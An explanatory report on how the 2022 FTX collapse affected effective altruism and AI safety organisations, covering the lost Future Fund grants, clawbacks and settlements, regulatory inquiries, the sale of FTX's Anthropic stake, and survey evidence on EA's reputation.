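# The FTX collapse and the calls to separate AI risk advocacy from effective altruism

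## How were effective altruism, AI risk and FTX connected?

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known donor to effective altruism (EA), a movement that aims to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Much of the work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence had developed within EA, and some depended on his money. In 2023 some people argued that AI safety (research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI, here mainly catastrophic harm) needed its own institutions, spokespeople and name. Critics meanwhile used the connection to discredit warnings about AI, and by 2026 US officials were attacking EA by name.

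### From malaria nets to AI

EA began as an argument about charity. In 2007 two hedge fund employees in the United States started GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" followed in 2011. Effective altruists argued that donors should ask whether a sum does more good as malaria nets or as something else, and should follow the answer even when it is emotionally unappealing. The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism*, an explainer from the month of FTX's bankruptcy, cites The Economist as saying that effective altruists gave most of their money to global health and development and to animal welfare.

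AI became a concern within effective altruism when some members applied the same comparison to people who do not exist yet. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the project saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If a trillion people who might live later also count, it saves about a million. By this reasoning, even very small reductions in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects) can do more good than almost any ordinary charity.

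Ord estimated how large the various risks are in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI whose goals conflict with ours at one in ten. His estimates were one in thirty for engineered pandemics, about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change, and one in ten thousand for all natural risks together. These are one philosopher's considered guesses, and other people's differ by orders of magnitude. But anyone who accepted both the arithmetic and roughly this ranking had a strong reason to work on AI, especially because very few people were doing it.

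Concern about AI risk doesn't strictly depend on this arithmetic. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this century really is one in ten, the eight billion people alive today have reason enough to care, so a person can take AI risk seriously and still think longtermism is nonsense. In 2022, though, the people who argued for one usually argued for the other, largely for institutional reasons.

Four kinds of institution did most to connect effective altruism with AI risk. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, advised graduates and ranked AI among the most pressing problems. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the movement's conferences and online forum, and supported student groups at universities. Those groups ran introductory reading courses, and some also taught AI safety. In 2021 the Cambridge group began a course on the safety of artificial general intelligence that many later recruits to the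 field took. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, made AI risk a priority in 2016. A student could hear about AI risk from a campus group, take advice from 80,000 Hours and end up in a research job, with each step partly funded by Open Philanthropy.

Worry about AI is much older than effective altruism or FTX. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose we did not quite mean, and the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine that could design better machines might set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the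 philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, years before EA had a name. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, reached similar conclusions from within computer science. EA brought money and a steady supply of recruits to a concern that already existed. The two are not entirely separate, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom both went on to shape EA's thinking and both their institutes took money from EA donors.

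### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

One of those recruits, Bankman-Fried, went into finance. He was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2012 when MacAskill visited to promote "earning to give", in which a talented graduate takes a highly paid job instead of joining a charity and donates much of the salary. Bankman-Fried was persuaded. Earning to give was one career path among several in EA, and by 2015 80,000 Hours was advising most of its readers to do something else, so The Week overstates when it describes EA as a whole as a philosophy of doing good through the pursuit of wealth. Bankman-Fried was nevertheless the most prominent example of earning to give.

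Bankman-Fried went first to the trading firm Jane Street. In 2017 he worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism and started Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm, with colleagues and lenders who came largely from EA circles. In early 2018 a group of Alameda's senior people left after a dispute with him over his management and conduct. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that some of them had warned EA leaders, including MacAskill, about him. Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 and moved it to the Bahamas in 2021. By January 2022 investors valued the exchange at $32 billion. According to The Week, he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that May that he was committed to giving away 99% of his wealth.

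The FTX Future Fund was the main channel for the AI-related part of that giving. It opened in February 2022 as a branch of the FTX Foundation, and its launch announcement named Bankman-Fried as the foundation's primary funder. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had come from Open Philanthropy, was chief executive, and the other founding team members were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), a blog post that reproduced part of the announcement, lists the fund's interests, starting with the safe development of AI, followed by catastrophic biological risk. The team especially wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and wrote that it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion in 2022.

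The working plan was more modest. According to *EA updates for April 2022* (2022), a monthly digest for members of the movement, the fund meant to distribute $100 million that year and possibly much more. That would bring it level with Open Philanthropy, until then the largest funder of EA-related projects. The fund also recruited "regrantors", outside people who could use their own judgement to recommend grants from its money. The fund lasted about nine months. *Future Fund*, its entry in the EA Forum's wiki, puts its grants over that time at around $100 million.

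This arrangement left EA, and AI safety with it, unusually exposed for two reasons. The field had relied on one very large donor and now had two, and people began to plan around both. The same few people also held many of the important roles, which would have made it hard for an outsider to distinguish the donor from the cause. MacAskill had helped to found the movement, had steered Bankman-Fried towards finance, sat on the Future Fund's team, and in August 2022 published the main popular book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*. Bankman-Fried was also an early investor in Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI staff had founded with an emphasis on safety.

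### The collapse

FTX promised customers that their money would be safe and used only for their own trades on the exchange, but Bankman-Fried moved much of it to Alameda. A federal appeals court later wrote that he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" and had spent customers' funds on real estate, political contributions and investments (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Alameda looked solvent because it held large amounts of FTT, a token that FTX had created. FTT had value only as long as people trusted FTX, so a loss of confidence in the exchange would drain customers' accounts and, at the same time, ruin Alameda, which owed them the money.

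FTX collapsed in November 2022. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, showing how much of it was FTT. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, and customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. FTX stopped paying out on 8 November. Binance agreed that day to buy the company and backed out the next. On 10 November the Future Fund's whole team resigned and told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried stepped down. Bahamian police arrested him on 12 December. A New York jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024.

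At the sentencing, Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Bankman-Fried has never accepted this account. In an October 2026 prison interview with The Economist, he called FTX a legitimate business that had suffered a run on the bank. McKay (2026) replies in *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please* that FTX was already insolvent when the run began, and the order of events supports this. A run can ruin a sound bank because banks legally lend out deposits and cannot call in the loans overnight, but FTX had told its customers that it did not lend out their deposits.

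In Bankman-Fried's favour, most customers have since got their money back, in a sense. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) puts cumulative payments at 105% of customers' allowed claims, with some disputed claims still open. But the bankruptcy court fixed each claim in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, near the bottom of the market. A customer who had left one bitcoin with FTX had a claim for roughly $17,000 and missed the bitcoin's later gains. Full repayment would not undo the crime either. On appeal, Bankman-Fried objected that the trial judge had excluded evidence that his investments were sound and would eventually have repaid everyone. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the court's reply that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, however strongly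 he believed that he might return it.

The Second Circuit upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, sentence and $11 billion forfeiture order on 12 June 2026. He asked the Supreme Court to review the case on 10 September. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, his two questions are whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in this type of prosecution and whether such a crushing fine is constitutional. The government's response was due on 16 November, and in late October the Court's docket showed no date for a decision on whether to hear the case.

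He is also seeking a pardon from President Trump. The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026) reported in June that the Justice Department's website listed his application. The Senate has since passed a resolution against a pardon without opposition, and Bankman-Fried calls the effort "an uphill battle". Neither route had freed him by early December 2026. In the same October interview, McKay notes, he praised Anthropic and said that if the company helped make AI safer, this would at least "break up the solid wall of negativity a bit."

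### Nineteen days

EA's leaders immediately disavowed the fraud. MacAskill wrote on Twitter that month that earning to give in no way justifies fraud. If nothing else had happened, the affair might have remained a story about crypto and philanthropy that mattered mainly to people in the movement.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. AI risk advocacy, the public and political argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that something should be done about it, had until then reached a fairly small audience, but now it was front-page news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google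 DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Reporters and legislators looking for people who had studied this risk over the past decade would soon find effective altruism, and most people who had heard of effective altruism had last heard of it in connection with Bankman-Fried.

Sam Bankman-Fried's trial ran through October 2023, while the British government was preparing for the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The jury returned its verdict on the day the summit closed.

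## What did AI risk organisations lose when FTX failed?

When a donor is exposed as a fraud, a charity loses the rest of any grant it was promised. The donor's bankruptcy estate, which has to collect what it can for creditors, may also demand back the money the charity received, even if the charity has already spent it. The charity needs lawyers, its regulator may open an inquiry, and court filings publicly link the charity to the fraudster. AI safety organisations experienced all of these problems between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

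### Promised grants

The Future Fund said it had awarded $160 million in grants by 1 September 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported in the week of the bankruptcy. This is the total awarded, and the fund had already paid many of the grants, though some accounts treat it as the sum that grantees never received. Four recipients connected with AI safety (Effective Ventures, the Center for AI Safety, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Alignment Research Center) had together received about $38 million from FTX and its foundation. The unpaid amount was probably well below $160 million, though it is hard to say by how much.

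ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) gives a larger total by adding more than $50 million from regrantors to the $160 million. This probably counts some grants twice. By mid-2022 the fund had made $132 million in grants and investments, which already included $31 million from regrantors, and it expected to make another $25 million soon, for a total of nearly $160 million.

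The fund classed $20 million of the $132 million, or about 15%, as AI, compared with $34 million for effective altruism itself and $30 million for biological risk and recovery from catastrophes. The 76 AI grants averaged about $260,000, while the fund's other grants averaged about $600,000. Regrantors had chosen 60 of the 76. Two-thirds of regrants across all subjects were for less than $50,000, so many of the AI recipients were probably individuals or very new groups with little in reserve.

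AI safety stood to lose more than the $20 million, because some of the effective altruism money paid for field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people to work on problems, including AI). For example, Fortune lists $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supported the student groups where many AI safety researchers started.

A missing payment did less harm to an organisation with other funding than to a researcher living on a single Future Fund grant, who had no other resources to continue the work. ProPublica, a news organisation unconnected to AI safety, had a grant from Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family's foundation. When the foundation put the 2023 and 2024 instalments on hold, ProPublica told its staff that it would continue the work with other resources.

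### Clawbacks

In a clawback, a bankrupt company's estate recovers payments the company made before it failed. US bankruptcy law lets an estate undo a payment from the previous two years if the company meant to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got too little in return. A recipient who acted in good faith may keep the money only to the extent that it gave the company something of value, such as office chairs. A charity has usually given its donor nothing, so acting in good faith is not much of a defence. Congress gave charities some protection in 1998, but only for gifts from individuals. The Future Fund was so new that all its grants fell within the two-year period.

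Although this seems harsh on a charity that spent the money as the donor asked, a rule that spared charities would have left more of the loss with FTX's customers, who were also innocent and had received nothing for their money.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, decided to return its $1.25 million FTX grant before the legal question was settled. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to customers or creditors. It called the decision particularly easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. ARC returned the grant in 2024, less its legal and administrative expenses.

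Effective Ventures had far more to return. It consisted of two linked charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other projects. In *EV updates*, from December 2023, it announced that the two charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It promised that new donations would not go towards the settlement, because the money had come either from FTX itself or from a donor who had agreed to this use.

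Lightcone Infrastructure runs a conference campus in Berkeley and LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. It had received about $4 million from FTX and, by the time of the collapse, had spent almost all of it on an office for AI safety researchers, the forum and related work. Lightcone offered the FTX estate a large fraction of its remaining assets, but the estate turned the offer down and sued. According to *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal Lightcone published in late 2024, it ended up returning about half of the grants and spending the equivalent of another 15% on legal fees. The case also took up most of its head's energy for a year.

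Together with an associated company, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of work on existential risk, provided $1.7 million for the settlement. In return, he would halve his future donations to Lightcone until he had held back $1.29 million. In effect, part of what Tallinn would have given to AI safety in later years went to FTX's creditors.

The FTX estate sought money back from recipients of all kinds. The Metropolitan Museum of Art agreed to return its donations, and the University of Toronto said it would return a research grant of nearly $500,000, as Legal Dive reported. *FTX Examiner Report*, an EA Forum post, quotes the May 2024 findings of Robert Cleary, the bankruptcy court's independent examiner. By then the estate had listed over 1,200 charitable donations and recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Effective Ventures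 alone accounted for well over a third of that money.

Cleary also found that the estate's lawyers had decided not to pursue the smallest donations, because doing so would cost more than it recovered. But nobody outside knew the cut-off, and the post mentions many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters. An estate normally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring such claims, so a small grantee in the United States could have spent until November 2024 wondering whether to keep the money aside. For someone on a modest research grant, that anxiety may have mattered more than any of the losses included in the totals.

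### Regulators and court filings

Eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the British half of Effective Ventures reported itself to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money at the time. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December 2022 and took seventeen months to finish it.

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) is fairly favourable about what the trustees did after the collapse. They set the FTX money apart. They also sought clearance from the National Crime Agency, because handling suspected criminal money can be a crime in Britain. The charity then returned $4,246,503 as its share of the settlement, leaving a share of $22,540,000 for the American charity.

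The Commission's findings about the period before the collapse were less favourable. While they were trustees of the charity, Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, though the Commission did not name either man. It found that people could not always tell whether the two were acting for the charity or for the foundation. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX failed, and the charity had no dedicated finance team until that year. The Commission found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests, or that any conflict over the FTX money had gone unmanaged. Both resigned as trustees during the inquiry.

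These findings suggest a charity that had grown faster than its controls, and they don't support the idea that its leaders were in on the fraud. Effective Ventures had also commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the organisation had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust. The conclusion is also narrow, because a person can know nothing of a crime and still have ignored good reasons to distrust the criminal. Effective Ventures itself acknowledged that knowledge of criminal activity was not the only concern.

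When Effective Ventures announced the settlement, it also said that its projects would become independent legal entities over the next year or two. One reason was that the previous year had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many projects together. 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, for example, belonged to the same legal entities, so a claim against one project was a problem for all of them.

On 25 October 2023, during Bankman-Fried's trial and a week before the Bletchley Park summit, FTX's new management asked the bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco nonprofit behind the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that, according to the motion, FTX had transferred "at least $6.5 million" to CAIS in 2022. The payments ran from May to September.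 PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) quotes the estate's complaint that CAIS had "rejected" its requests for a voluntary account of the money, after a phone call in August and emails in early October.

The motion is weak evidence against CAIS. The $6.5 million figure comes from the estate's records of FTX's payments. An estate makes such requests to find out where money went, and this one did not accuse CAIS of taking part in the fraud. It is also normal not to volunteer information to a party that may sue you. The lawyers Lightcone consulted all advised it to hold off replying to the estate, though its head later came to think this was a mistake. Still, anyone who searched for CAIS that week could read that a leading voice on AI extinction risk had received millions of dollars from Bankman-Fried and was resisting questions about it.

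### The Anthropic shares

FTX's largest contribution to AI by far was an investment of $500 million in Anthropic shares in 2022, around 25 times what the Future Fund had granted for AI by the middle of that year. The shares carried no voting rights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he kept Bankman-Fried off the board, so FTX had no formal say in how the company was run.

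Anthropic could keep the $500 million because, unlike a charity, it had given FTX shares in return, which the estate could sell. *Sam Bankman-Fried May Be The Best Venture Capitalist In Prison History* (2026), a post on a personal finance blog, describes the sales. In March 2024 the estate sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million to a group that included Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer. In June it sold the remaining 15 million shares at $30 each, for about $450 million. The total of roughly $1.3 billion went into the estate for FTX's customers and other creditors, and none of it went to AI safety organisations.

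The same post estimates that the estate could have made $29 billion to $79 billion more by 2026 if it had waited to sell. The figure depends heavily on Anthropic's valuation and on how much later share issues would have diluted the stake. Counting this missed gain as the real loss to AI safety seems wrong, or at least too generous to Bankman-Fried. He had promised to give away nearly all his wealth, but he had used customers' money for his investments, so the customers had the better claim to any gains. If he had owned the shares honestly, FTX would have been a different company, and perhaps one that could not have afforded them.

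### One very large donor again

For the field as a whole, the money FTX would have given in later years probably mattered more than the money it took back. Lightcone, for example, recalls that FTX encouraged it to expand aggressively when it was setting up its campus, although FTX never funded the campus directly.

Open Philanthropy could not easily replace the lost money. Moskovitz's fortune depended heavily on shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, which lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. In November Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX money to apply for help, but it also paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out what it could afford. It resumed in January 2023 with a stricter standard for grants. Projects that might have had a choice of two large funders a year earlier were now competing for grants from one.

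AI safety as a whole did not become poorer. The interest that followed ChatGPT brought in new money, including £100 million that the British government announced in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI models, and Tallinn and other private donors kept giving. But a government taskforce would not fund an online forum or campaigns to slow AI down, and many independent groups could realistically turn only to Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and a handful of smaller donors.

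Lightcone's three main funders, for example, had been the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving. The Future Fund disappeared. Open Philanthropy declined to contribute to a settlement with the estate, and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna make their grants, later stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone attributes this to worries about Moskovitz's reputation, and believes that most of the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. With half of Tallinn's future support going towards the settlement, Lightcone estimated very roughly that its remaining funding was a sixth of what its 2022 funders had provided. Its annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million, and it got through 2023 partly on gifts of $1 million each from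 Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who had both made their fortunes in cryptocurrency.

Lightcone was asking readers for money when it wrote this, and it was unusually exposed, with a lawsuit and a sometimes controversial community around it. Most AI safety organisations kept Open Philanthropy's support. But after the Future Fund closed, an organisation that Moskovitz no longer wanted to be associated with had no other donor as large to ask.

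## How much did the scandal damage the reputation of EA and of AI risk claims?

FTX's collapse considerably reduced trust in effective altruism (EA) among its own members, but had little effect on EA's standing with the general public, most of whom had never heard of the movement. The effect on officials, journalists and AI researchers, whose opinion matters most for AI policy, is much harder to establish. Public concern about AI did not fall along with EA's standing, and by some measures it rose sharply in 2023.

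Most of the evidence about EA's reputation comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, because few outsiders had any reason to survey such a small movement. Rethink Priorities had some interest in finding reassuring results, but it also published unwelcome ones.

### The general public

Polls can overstate how many people know what effective altruism is. In 2023 YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with it. David Moss's *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) gives a good reason to doubt that figure. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about "globally neutral advocacy", a term its researchers had made up, over 12% said they had heard of it. Rethink Priorities therefore asks people who say they know of EA to explain it in their own words, and counts only those whose answers suggest that they do.

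By this method, about 3% of US adults had heard of EA in early October 2023, as Bankman-Fried's trial was starting. A stricter reading of their answers puts the figure at about 1%. Rethink Priorities had found similarly low figures in May 2022, six months before the collapse. Between those dates, the press often described Bankman-Fried as an effective altruist, but few people seem to have learned the term from this coverage.

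Rethink Priorities has since asked about EA in Pulse, a large survey of American attitudes to charity and various causes. In the second wave, from February to April 2025, it questioned about 5,600 adults. Only 1–2% had heard of EA, while 20% said they had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% of FTX. Of those who knew of EA, 65–70% felt positively about it and 20–28% negatively. On these figures, well under 1% of American adults had both heard of EA and disliked it.

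FTX seems to have hurt EA's reputation among people who know of both. In the 2025 survey, people who had heard of EA but not FTX rated EA 5.6 on average, compared with 4.4 among those who had heard of both. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) describes a similar pattern in the first wave, from the previous summer. Nine people mentioned FTX when they explained what EA was. All nine felt negatively about EA, and they made up over half of everyone who did.

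These numbers are very small, since only 73 of the 4,890 people in the first wave showed any sign of having heard of EA. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of FTX from the kind of person who knows about it, because someone who follows the news closely enough to have heard of both FTX and EA might have been more critical of EA anyway.

### Students

Students matter more to AI safety than the average adult does, because the field recruits heavily at universities. They are also more likely to know of EA. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* estimates that before the collapse, 7% of American students had heard of EA, or 2.8% by the stricter standard.

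Rethink Priorities surveyed students on university campuses between November 2022 and February 2023. Ben West's *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports that of the 233 students who had encountered EA, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. West, who was then running the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), first gave the figure as 18 (7.7%), but five of those students had not encountered EA. With a sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%, so the correction makes little difference.

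The same reader objected, more convincingly, that the interviewers had asked the wrong question. They asked students what they thought effective altruism meant, and where and when they had first heard of it. A student who had heard of EA from a friend in 2021, and had come to think less of it because of FTX, could answer both questions fully without mentioning FTX. The 5.6% is therefore the share of students for whom FTX was among the first things to come to mind, and the share who thought less of EA because of it may have been considerably larger. The reader suggested asking people directly whether they had any concerns about EA. The interviews also ended eight months before Bankman-Fried's trial put him back in the news.

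In May 2023, CEA asked university group organisers how worried they were about their group's image on campus. The average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect from it. This is mildly reassuring, although organisers mostly meet students who come to their groups and may not hear from those the scandal put off.

### EA's own members

EA's members reacted much more strongly. Rethink Priorities and CEA surveyed 1,312 members in December 2022, and Rethink Priorities published the findings in March 2023 as *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. On average, members rated their satisfaction with the EA community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November.

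Half a point is a fairly large drop, because most answers fall within a narrow range towards the top of the scale. People who are deeply dissatisfied with a movement tend to leave it, and then they don't fill in its surveys. Of the members who gave a rating for both dates, 43% were less satisfied than before and only 4% were more satisfied. However, West took the surveys as a whole to show that FTX had not affected sentiment towards EA very much.

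Members mostly blamed the people and organisations at the centre of the movement and kept their faith in its ideas. FTX had given 58% of them concerns about EA's central organisations, and 31% had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures, but only 25% had concerns about its principles. Members who prioritised AI and other long-term risks were less troubled than those who prioritised global poverty, and less inclined to distance themselves from EA in public. So there was little sign in the first weeks that FTX was driving out people who worried about AI in particular.

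Members' satisfaction fell slightly further over the next year, from an average of 6.99 in December 2022 to 6.77 among the 398 who answered around the end of 2023 (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024, *Updates on community health survey results*). Among members asked what they had done differently, 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas, and only 6% had permanently stopped promoting them. Many members seem to have concluded that the ideas were sound but the name had become a liability. The survey could not easily reach people who had left altogether, so it probably understates how many gave up on both the name and the ideas.

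### Pledges, donations and other scandals

*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (October 2023), a compilation of public data, is bleaker than the surveys. New pledges to Giving What We Can were about 70% below their 2022 rate. The movement's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month for more than two years before the collapse and lost about 153 a month afterwards. The number of people who donated through EA Funds, which pools gifts and makes grants with them, had grown year on year in every month since its launch in 2017. It began to fall in December 2022 and was down about 20% by September 2023.

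Staff at several of the organisations agreed that something had gone wrong but disagreed about how much of it FTX had caused. Publicity for MacAskill's book had made the second half of 2022 unusually good, so almost any later period would have looked poor by comparison. Luke Freeman, the head of Giving What We Can, thought that FTX had done more damage than most members realised, but that the compilation overstated it. Angelina Li's *Estimating EA growth rates* (2023) projected a 44% fall in pledges for the whole year. At 80,000 Hours, several measures of interest dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered in the third quarter.

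Some of the decline had little to do with reputation and happened because the FTX collapse led EA organisations to do less outreach. As part of the legal response, the board overseeing Giving What We Can told it to pause its campaigns at the end of 2022, normally its best season for pledges. CEA and other organisations also cut back.

The economy probably also explains part of the fall, since high inflation and falling markets left donors with less to give. But the compilation gives fairly persuasive evidence that the economy was not the only cause. Bitcoin had already lost about two-thirds of its value in the year before FTX failed, yet the number of donors kept growing until the month after the bankruptcy. Donors having less money would not explain why activity on the EA Forum stopped growing at about the same time. Freeman also noticed that existing pledgers, including well-known ones,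 had become less willing to recommend Giving What We Can, which is more direct evidence of damage to its reputation.

EA had other scandals in this period. In early 2023, members learned of sexual misconduct by a prominent figure in the movement. Nick Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent in the 1990s, and some members found the apology inadequate. Members also argued about the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue. In September a dispute broke out over how Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, had treated its staff. The December 2022 survey came before most of this, so it best isolates FTX's effect. Later figures reflect the scandals' combined effect, and Freeman thought that each had made the others worse.

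In the follow-up survey, 304 members gave reasons for dissatisfaction with the community, and 13% of them named FTX as a very important one. Another 4% named OpenAI, whose board had briefly dismissed its chief executive that November, and 3% named scandals involving harassment. FTX was clearly the largest scandal, but more of these members, 16%, named the movement's heavy emphasis on AI and other long-term risks.

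CEA reported in early 2026 that the number of people taking part in its programmes had grown by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate declines in the previous two years. Attendance at its main conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943. CEA was counting its own programmes and had made growth its priority, so these figures are better evidence of how well it could recruit than of what outsiders thought of EA.

### From EA courses to AI safety courses

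At some universities, students were much keener on AI safety than on EA. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, written in June 2023 by an organiser who had worked with groups at MIT and Harvard, reports that AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications as EA ones, with similar publicity. Around two dozen students who had won or done very well in international competitions took part in the AI safety programmes, but very few took part in the EA ones. The organiser believed the ratio was only slightly lower at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge. In the Netherlands, about 291 students completed an introductory EA course in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, while organisers there noticed a lot of interest in AI safety.

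FTX may have contributed to this, but there are simpler explanations. ChatGPT had just made AI an exciting subject on campus. A technical course attracts students with technical skills and may help them find a job. Students can also worry about AI without accepting that they should devote their careers to doing the most good. The MIT organiser thought the scandals had hurt EA's reputation, but found that they affected top students much less than expected, because most of those students saw FTX as a story about crypto. MIT's AI safety group was also new that year, so there was no earlier ratio to compare with the five to one.

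Interest in EA courses later recovered in at least some places. Joris P of CEA reported that a set of university groups averaged 32 applications each for their introductory courses in autumn 2024, up from 14 a year earlier. These groups were not typical, because CEA had chosen them for extra help, including mentoring over the summer. Still, mentoring the organisers would probably not have doubled applications if students saw the EA name as toxic.

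### Officials, journalists and AI researchers

People who deal with AI policy are far more likely than the average American to have heard of both EA and FTX. Pulse respondents who had heard of both thought less of EA, and policy professionals probably do too, but a survey of the general public reaches too few of them to check. A reader of the 2024 results said that the most useful survey would cover groups such as people in technology and policy. Moss agreed that this would be valuable, but said it would need a separate study, which Rethink Priorities would gladly run if it were funded.

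Without such a study, people mostly relied on impressions. West had heard that people in policy were "unusually spooked by FTX" and found this plausible. He also suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimated how much their colleagues cared about EA's troubles. He could easily be right, since members of a disgraced group tend to think about the disgrace more than outsiders do.

*Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, another essay from 2023, is much gloomier. It refers to the "reputational collapse" of EA and argues that promoting EA could now harm people in policy careers by making others more likely to associate them with the movement. The essay gives no figures for the collapse. Moss replied with survey results that suggested much milder damage, but they covered EA's members, students and the general public, so they could not show that the essay was wrong about policy circles. EA's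 leaders also rated the damage in 2023, though they too were judging from inside the movement.

A poor reputation in these circles could do harm that no national poll would detect. For example, a bill may change because three of the ten officials working on it distrust anyone from EA. Even officials who don't disapprove of EA themselves might avoid people from it if they expect a hostile newspaper story about taking advice from Bankman-Fried's friends.

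Government actions in 2023 are better evidence about the reputation of AI risk claims than about that of EA. Within a year of FTX's bankruptcy, the British government had funded a taskforce on advanced AI and hosted the Bletchley Park summit, so the scandal clearly had not made governments unwilling to take up the subject. This is weaker evidence about EA's reputation because officials can take a risk seriously and still prefer not to be associated with the people who first warned about it.

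### Did people stop believing in the risk?

Public interest in AI risk grew rapidly while interest in EA fell. Li projected that Google searches for existential risk from advanced AI would rise by 269% in 2023, and that searches for effective altruism would fall by 21%. EA still attracted more than twice as many searches as AI risk. Part of EA's decline was a return to normal after November 2022, when many people had looked it up because of FTX. Searches also measure curiosity rather than belief.

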